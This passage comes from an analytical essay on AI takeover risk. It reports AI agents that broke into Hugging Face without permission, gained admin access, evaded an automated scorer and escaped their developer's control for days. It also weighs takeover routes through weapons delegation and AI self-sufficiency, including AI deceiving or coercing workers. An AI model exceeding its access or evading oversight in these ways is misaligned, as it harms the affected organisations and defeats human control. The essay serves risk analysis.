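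The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they were concentrating on the automated scorer and could easily have concentrated on human investigators instead. They might have tried, but it is less clear that they would have succeeded. Unlike an automated scorer, human investigators can become suspicious, change their methods or call in outside help, and METR had found only months earlier that agents were weak at dealing with such adversaries. Once OpenAI realised what was happening, it began shutting the agents down within a day or so, which fits METR's conclusion that a rogue deployment could not survive a determined response.

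"More than 50%" therefore seems too high as a measure of the whole distance to takeover. It covers how agents are inclined to behave but leaves out most of the difficulty of staying hidden for months while a company, and later a government, could still intervene. There is much better evidence for the early part of Cotra's route. Agents gained administrator access inside an AI company, and a different model later used what they had left behind. Both happened without any plan for a takeover, so agents with one might get further.

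### Measured against the six conditions

The incident met two of the six conditions for a system like Skynet, in a limited form. The agents' goals conflicted with people's, since the agents knowingly broke into systems they had no permission to enter, but they had no apparent wish to harm anyone. They also escaped OpenAI's control for a time. OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for their computing power, so this was not a rogue deployment in the fullest sense. But OpenAI did not know what they were doing, and for several days they used its computers for purposes it would have forbidden.

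The agents partly met the condition of doing long, difficult work without supervision. Hundreds of them divided up a complicated project and sustained it, but only for days. People were slow to respond and missed warnings for almost two months, but Hugging Face shut the agents out before it knew what they were, and OpenAI then stopped them at the source.

The agents could not have kept running without people. They used OpenAI's chips and electricity, and most of the agents on the board disappeared when their runs ended. They also had no way to use force. The credentials they stole gave them access to software and data, but Forlini notes that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have been much more serious.

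## Access to weapons and nuclear command

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no weapons, whereas the government gives Skynet its weapons. Real governments have only partly moved toward doing this. Armed forces already use AI to advise the people who choose targets. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves exist in limited forms, and the United States wants more of them. No government has publicly given a machine sole control over launching nuclear weapons.

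### AI that advises commanders

The US military's Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets in drone footage, satellite images and other data, and people decide what to attack. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An attack could then go ahead unless a person stopped it, whereas now a person has to start it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems,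 though it acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

These passages come from a chapter about the future and contain no order to build such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said human judgement would remain central to every targeting decision.

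A system that only gives advice can still do harm if it controls what a commander sees. It could leave out signs that a building is full of civilians, or rank a doubtful target first. An officer with 45 seconds per target would have little chance of noticing.

### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

Since about 1980, navies have used guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own. The main US rule for such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon's design must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

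The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgement in advance by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before that edition, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop, which is stricter than what the directive requires.

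The directive does impose demanding checks. Three senior officials must generally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They must verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop the attack or get instructions from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching it off, and testers must check for unexpected behaviour. If the developers make substantial changes to its algorithms, the weapon needs new approval.

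A weapon that met all these requirements would be a poor basis for Skynet, but the directive has exceptions. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover agents that attack computers (the kind of AI that has escaped its developers' control so far) and probably does not cover much of the software that recommends targets.

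Outsiders also struggle to find out how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

### The changes of 2026

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. In July, while the update was pending, Just Security argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to describe very different systems.

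The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to give national security staff the most advanced AI models "without delay". It also requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the memorandum and an order on AI security as a more cautious approach. The civil liberties group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both views are partly right, since the memorandum demands control over AI systems but leaves less time to establish it.

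Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision is meant to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during a battle, but it could also make a loss of control harder to reverse. A developer who discovered a dangerous fault in a model could not shut down the military's copy without that approval. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers.

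The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that on September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. He argued that the military's procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, although people still fly many of them by remote control.

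The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to exist by October 1, 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further guidance on December 2. The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. Combat should expose a weapon that does not work, but it may not expose one that has learned the wrong goal.

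International rules add few constraints, and no treaty specifically governing autonomous weapons is in force. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and gave an expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states told the group in a joint statement in September 2025 that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement. Close American allies have standards about as flexible as Washington's. Britain, for example, requires "appropriate human oversight".

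### Who can launch nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the checks that an order is genuine or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. The provision is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties, and it does not stop the military from using AI to interpret warnings of an attack or advise the president.

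In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. It is not a treaty, neither country can verify that the other is complying, and Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, took no part.

American policy has since become less clear. A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. Congress's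 statement of policy still stands, and nothing public suggests that the government intends to automate a launch. But the statute mainly covers what happens after the president decides, whereas the framework also covered the information the president receives beforehand.

That information matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could overrule the satellite system because his reasons for doubt did not depend on it. If the same AI system interpreted the satellite data, the radar and the intelligence reports,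 the person in charge might have no independent reason to disbelieve it.

### Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet system

The nearest historical case to Skynet is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), an article in Wired, describes how the system worked:

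1. During a crisis, a senior official switched it on.
2. Sensors monitored Soviet territory for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. If they detected an attack, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. As long as it could, it left the decision to them.
4. If the links were dead, it bypassed the normal chain of command and gave launch authority to a crew in a deep bunker.
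5. If the crew decided to launch, command rockets would fly across the country, sending launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

On this account, Perimeter could not switch itself on, and it could not start a war or retaliate without the people in the bunker. It had no goals of its own and could not learn or revise its instructions. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version. But Russia has kept the details secret, and some other accounts describe a mode that needs no crew.

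Automation can also give people more time to decide. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, believed it made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. But this benefit depended on the sensors and on the judgement of a few isolated officers, who would have had almost no way to find out what was happening.

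### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how current language models might handle such decisions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and simulated accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

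At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or accommodated its opponent. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found much less nuclear use. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 runs. In each run, copies of a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but nuclear attacks were uncommon. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through post-training.

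The two experiments had different rules and options, so the gap between their results does not show that newer models are more warlike. Payne's game put nuclear use on a ladder of possible moves in a contest over territory and survival, which may have led the models to treat it as an ordinary tactic. As in the blackmail tests, a model may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, here one shaped by decades of Cold War strategy and fiction. No real lives were at stake, and twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a model would make any given choice in a real crisis.

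It is also unclear what people would have done in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive. Telling the models to simulate players with extreme traits, such as pacifists, made little difference.

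The effect of deadlines is the finding most likely to matter in practice, because military planners want AI advice most when they have little time. A model that gives cautious advice in a test without a deadline might recommend escalation when told that time is running out.

### What the companies allow

The armed forces depend on private companies for the most capable models, so those companies could in principle refuse to allow their models in weapons. Google was the first to try this. Thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against its work on Maven, and it decided not to renew the contract. That June it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership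 and that democracies should lead in AI.

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The Intercept later sued for records of these dealings, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described an intimate relationship between the four companies and the military. At least one company, Google, now has leading AI, models for controlling robots and a military customer, and has made no general promise to stay out of weapons.

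Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

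The courts have split on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

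Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Vincent reported in September that the military was already switching its classified work to other models (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

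Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court's majority still considered the software "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic had trained it and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains its models and could in theory update them, so the problem extends beyond this dispute. If a model picks up a harmful goal in training, the customer receives a model with that goal, even if the developer doesn't know about it.

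OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July principles, which say its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. How much this rules out depends on the contracts' exact terms. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published wording that barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every attack, and a limit worded this way could loosen whenever the Pentagon changed that policy.

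Anthropic says that AI is *not yet* reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so even its objection may not be permanent. A company's limits can delay the use of its model, but the Pentagon can turn to a competitor and has already done so.

### Delegation and time pressure

Governments could give an AI control of weapons, or the AI could break into the systems that control them.

A military can delegate weapons decisions to an AI system without any hostile plan at the start. If one side's weapons react in seconds, an opponent who waits for human approval may lose. Commanders therefore let a system act on its own against missiles, then against drones, then against whatever launched them. People are still involved, but they have less time and information to challenge the system's recommendations, and less reason to do so after many have been correct.

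An accident in the Iraq war shows that human supervisors can fail to stop an automated weapon's mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen. The accident happened because the system misclassified the jet, not because it had a wrong goal.

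Human judgement can also fail when no computer is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, yet argues for keeping human judgement in decisions to fire. A machine that made fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers could save lives. But a fault in a widely used model could affect every weapon that relied on it at once, whereas soldiers' mistakes are mostly independent of one another.

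Time pressure varies with the decision. Intercepting a missile may require a response within seconds, but commanders often have hours or days to consider an attack on a building. Nuclear-armed submarines are meant to survive a first strike, so a country that has them does not need a machine that retaliates immediately. The case for automation is therefore weakest for nuclear launch, where a mistake would do the most harm.

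### Unauthorised access

Breaking into weapons systems looks much harder than breaking into an AI company. Nuclear forces use isolated networks, authentication codes and crews who must act together, so administrator access to a computer would not be enough to launch a weapon. Conventional weapons have protections too, but drones and other networked equipment receive software updates and exchange data with many other systems, which gives an intruder more opportunities. To reduce this danger, Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering and tests of whether weapons can resist interference.

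Stolen access is also easier to lose than access that governments have granted. Once people discovered the intrusion, they could disconnect the equipment or refuse to refuel and rearm it. A system that governments had chosen to rely on would keep its access, its maintenance crews and its commanders' trust until it did something obviously wrong. Delegation is therefore the more plausible route to lasting control of military force.

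The two routes could also combine. In Cotra's scenario, armed forces could adopt models that rogue agents had already influenced, so the agents would not have to break into a weapon. However, most current autonomous weapons run specialised software for navigation and target recognition, so a harmful goal in a general-purpose model would not automatically spread to them. The danger would be greater if the military used general-purpose models to coordinate many weapons at once. The Pentagon's plan to buy models from several suppliers offers some protection, provided the models do not all share the same fault and no single model can control the rest.

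## Whether machines could keep running without people

An AI system that used weapons to kill the people who supply its electricity and chips would soon stop working, unless it was already self-sufficient.

This dependence gives people some protection. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. People would not have this protection against a system that planned badly or cared little about its own survival, such as the agents that accepted "permadeath" during the Hugging Face attack.

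multipliercg, in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, goes further and cites Cotra for the view that no lasting takeover is possible without self-sufficiency, but Cotra's own post is less absolute. It calls it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks.

### What would have to run by itself

The machines would have to do at least the following without help:

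- mine and purify quartz for silicon, and mine the metals for wiring, motors and batteries
- turn the silicon into wafers, etch chips on them, and build and service the lithography machines that do the etching
- build, cool and repair data centres
- run power plants and the electricity grid, and replace them as they wear out
- make robots, including their motors, gears and sensors, and repair them
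- carry materials and parts between all these places

AI systems would need robots to do this work, as well as the knowledge of how to do it. If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power plants, the grid might break down before the AI systems could build and deploy those robots. Cotra's test therefore depends on both what AI can do and how many robots are already in place.

Machines could keep running without people even if they did the work badly. Another Planned Obsolescence post uses farming as an example. If every farm worker vanished today, the tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything without people. Machines that had reached adequacy in producing AI could keep the whole chain going, however slowly and wastefully. "Supremacy" comes much later, when removing the people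 would raise output.

It could be hard to notice when machines become able to keep running without people. Companies would still employ people then because they would make the work go much better, and nobody would remove them all as a test.

### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated robot production for Epoch AI.

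| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is not a reliable trend. It started from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore considered a hypothetical case in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, demand becomes almost unlimited, and manufacturers have three years to respond.

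One estimate of how fast humanoid robot production could grow is based on the expansion of factories in wartime. US output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country entered the Second World War in earnest, and by 2.8 a year during mobilisation, a factor 2.2 times as high. For Soviet tanks, the yearly factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91, about 1.4 times as high. If humanoid production reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and its growth then accelerated to a similar degree, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

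Estimates based on factories and parts were lower. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most parts are plentiful, and the world already makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision gears called reducers, which trade an electric motor's high speed for more turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

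The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, an important type of reducer, each year. The humanoid in the study uses six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other buyers. Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding.

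Denain and Rivière concluded from these limits that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 was clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible if gear production grew aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures depend on the leap in ability at the end of 2027, which may not happen. But even the lowest is more than 90 times the output of 2025, so if capable robots were developed, manufacturing would limit their numbers for years rather than decades.

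### Robots that build robots

The Epoch AI study assumes that people manage and staff the factories. If robots could do all the work of making robots, each new batch would help make the next, and the number of robots would grow exponentially. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number might at first double about once a year. At that rate, 3 million robots would become 100 million in about five years.

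Forethought reached this figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. Each year, American manufacturing adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and worked day and night might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building factories for the extra robots would raise the cost, while free AI labour in design and management would lower it. Forethought's estimate was again about a year.

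Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that this AI is cheap and abundant, and that raw materials do not run short. Forethought calls its work a rough research note. The note's appendix is less definite than its main text and concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. If each doubling took three years, the number would grow from 3 million to 100 million in about 15 years.

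A more detailed argument uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, took the US government's 2017 tables for 402 industries, replaced human workers with robots and chips, and calculated how fast the whole system could expand. Its output doubled about every year, or in well under two years once Binder allowed for construction delays. The present economy grows much more slowly, partly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

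The tables cover the mines, power plants and machine tools behind each factory, so this estimate is better evidence than Forethought's calculation for a single sector. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changed the result. Abandoning fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first method. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly.

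Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. The calculation therefore estimates how fast a fully automated economy might grow, but not when one could exist.

It also treats a few remaining human jobs as a minor problem. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer to doubts about growth, but it assumes there are still people to do the work. In a machine economy without them, everything that depended on an essential human task would stop.

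### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

In an interview with Collier, Cotra discussed these questions with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years and, according to Planned Obsolescence, possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

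Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years, but he expects the physical machines to take much longer. He gives the example of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When he saw them working well on a university campus six years earlier, he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Once someone has a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable copies.

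Cotra's forecast leaves little time if the machines need 100 million humanoids. Even if there were 3 million at the end of 2030 and the number doubled every year, it would not reach 100 million until about the end of 2035, just before her forecast period ends in early 2036. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in about 2041. But Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could support an AI population of reasonable size, and many of them need not be humanoid. Factories could probably make that many in time, so her forecast depends more on what the robots can do than on how many there are.

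*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, supports Lee's view that machines spread slowly. Brooks's companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, yet in 2026 the market leader, Waymo, had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He argues that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

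But people had to build and install all of those technologies, which makes the technologies weaker evidence about robots that could build and install more robots. Brooks has also underestimated how fast hardware can spread. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he admits he was surprised that SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 rocket launches by 38 percent a year for eight years, doubling them roughly every two years.

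### Hands and touch

A robot has to apply the right amount of force to pick up an object without crushing it. Lee does not think today's humanoids come close to matching people at this, and Brooks has made the fullest argument that their current training will not fix this.

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already had good ways to record the important information and convert it into a form a computer could use. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. Tesla and Figure, another maker of humanoids, were training their robots largely on videos of people's hands, which leave out what the hands feel.

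They leave out a great deal. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, and machines need humanlike hands to keep running without people, Cotra's forecast is wrong.

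The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. A robotics researcher who commented on the essay as Oliver was struck that the woman needed only about 20 seconds to find a new method after a lifetime of relying on touch. His own group had built a soft robot hand that handled objects robustly without sensors. Brooks's argument is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He told another reader that he objected to training on ordinary video alone and did not rule out robots with other kinds of sensor.

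Machines might not need hands as capable as a human's. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Robots running Google DeepMind's latest model, released after Brooks wrote, have tied bows and handled pipettes in laboratory tests, but not reliably enough to settle the matter.

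Brooks therefore makes a strong case against the promise of humanoid makers that their robots will take over human jobs exactly as they are. His case is weaker if the jobs are changed to suit the robots. But people would have to make those changes in mines, power stations and chip plants while they were still around.

### Repair

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A person can work for 10, 20 or 30 years, and a cut finger heals by itself. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed robot fingers with enough strength, force and working life for real industrial use. Most factory robots still have two-fingered grippers or suction cups.

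How long robots last limits the size of a fleet and affects its cost. Once a fleet stops growing, its size equals the number of robots made each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million robots a year could sustain a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasted 10 years, but only 20 million if each lasted two.

A fleet of robots could keep running despite frequent breakdowns if the robots could repair one another. If every robot needed a day of another robot's work after each week of its own, repairs would take up about a seventh of the fleet's work, which is a large share but a sustainable one. Getting robots to do the repairs is the harder problem, because repair is some of the least predictable work in any factory. A robot assembling parts does much the same thing every time, but a repairer has to find out what has gone wrong, often in a cramped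 space and with a broken or dirty part. Robots would have to be able to repair power lines, pumps and chipmaking equipment as well as one another.

### Unwritten know-how

Even robots with excellent hands might lack the knowledge to replace human workers. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

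Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge before any disaster, because a shortage of chips already limits them and automation would help them build plants in more places. She adds that future AI may learn much faster than today's. It could read the manuals, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people are there mainly to deal with faults. If so, the remaining work depends on unwritten knowledge, which companies may find the hardest to record. The relearning in Cotra's second reply would also take time, and machines doing it by trial and error after people had gone would be using up their existing chips and spare parts. The machines' position would be much more secure if they had already run the plants for years under human supervision,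 which a company trying to save labour might well arrange.

### How many people the machines would still need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. The threat would change long before the number reached zero, because AI systems that needed only a few thousand people might be able to pay, deceive or coerce them.

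Lee doubts that the number will fall so far any time soon. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile to do the work its machines can't, and someone has to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. These jobs are spread across the world, so one small group of workers could not do them all. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs with specialised machines, keep a person for the rest, and expand.

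Existing robots still depend on people. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that each food delivery by robot needs at least three people: one to load the food, a customer to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars reached thousands of dark traffic lights. Some cars sent requests for a human to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

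A driverless car that needs someone to shut its door is a minor nuisance while people are around but would be useless without them, so a high rate of automation can be misleading evidence of self-sufficiency. Lee would change his mind if companies started buying large numbers of humanoid robots that could do whole jobs, since those could take over the last 1 percent. Cotra would become more doubtful if general-purpose robots stopped improving over the next couple of years. DeepMind's progress since their conversation slightly supports her view, but in its factory pilot a robot did only one part of a job in a plant full of people.

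On the present evidence, Lee is more convincing about the next 10 years. Cotra's forecast depends on rapid progress in robot hands, repair and factory knowledge at about the same time, followed by installation throughout the supply chain. But Lee's 50-year median seems too long if AI becomes as capable as he thinks it might, because that estimate is based on the past pace of robotics, when people did the research and built every factory.

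### People directed by AI

Machines could also rely on human workers instead of robots. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do at each step. Cotra suggests this as an intermediate stage in which the AI has all the expertise and needs only unskilled labour. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, although he expects it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse.

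Forethought treats AI-directed labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion. It estimates that better instructions might double each worker's output, better organisation might triple each firm's output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce, for a total gain of about tenfold. These are loose guesses, based partly on the differences between average and top workers and firms today.

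Having an AI direct human workers is by far the least speculative alternative to humanoid robots, because it needs only better AI and equipment that already exists. It would give the AI a dexterous workforce but would not make it self-sufficient, since the workers could strike, sabotage the equipment or die. It matters mainly as a step towards self-sufficiency, with people building the robots that later replace them. They might do so for wages, without knowing what the factories were for.

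### Biological and very small machines

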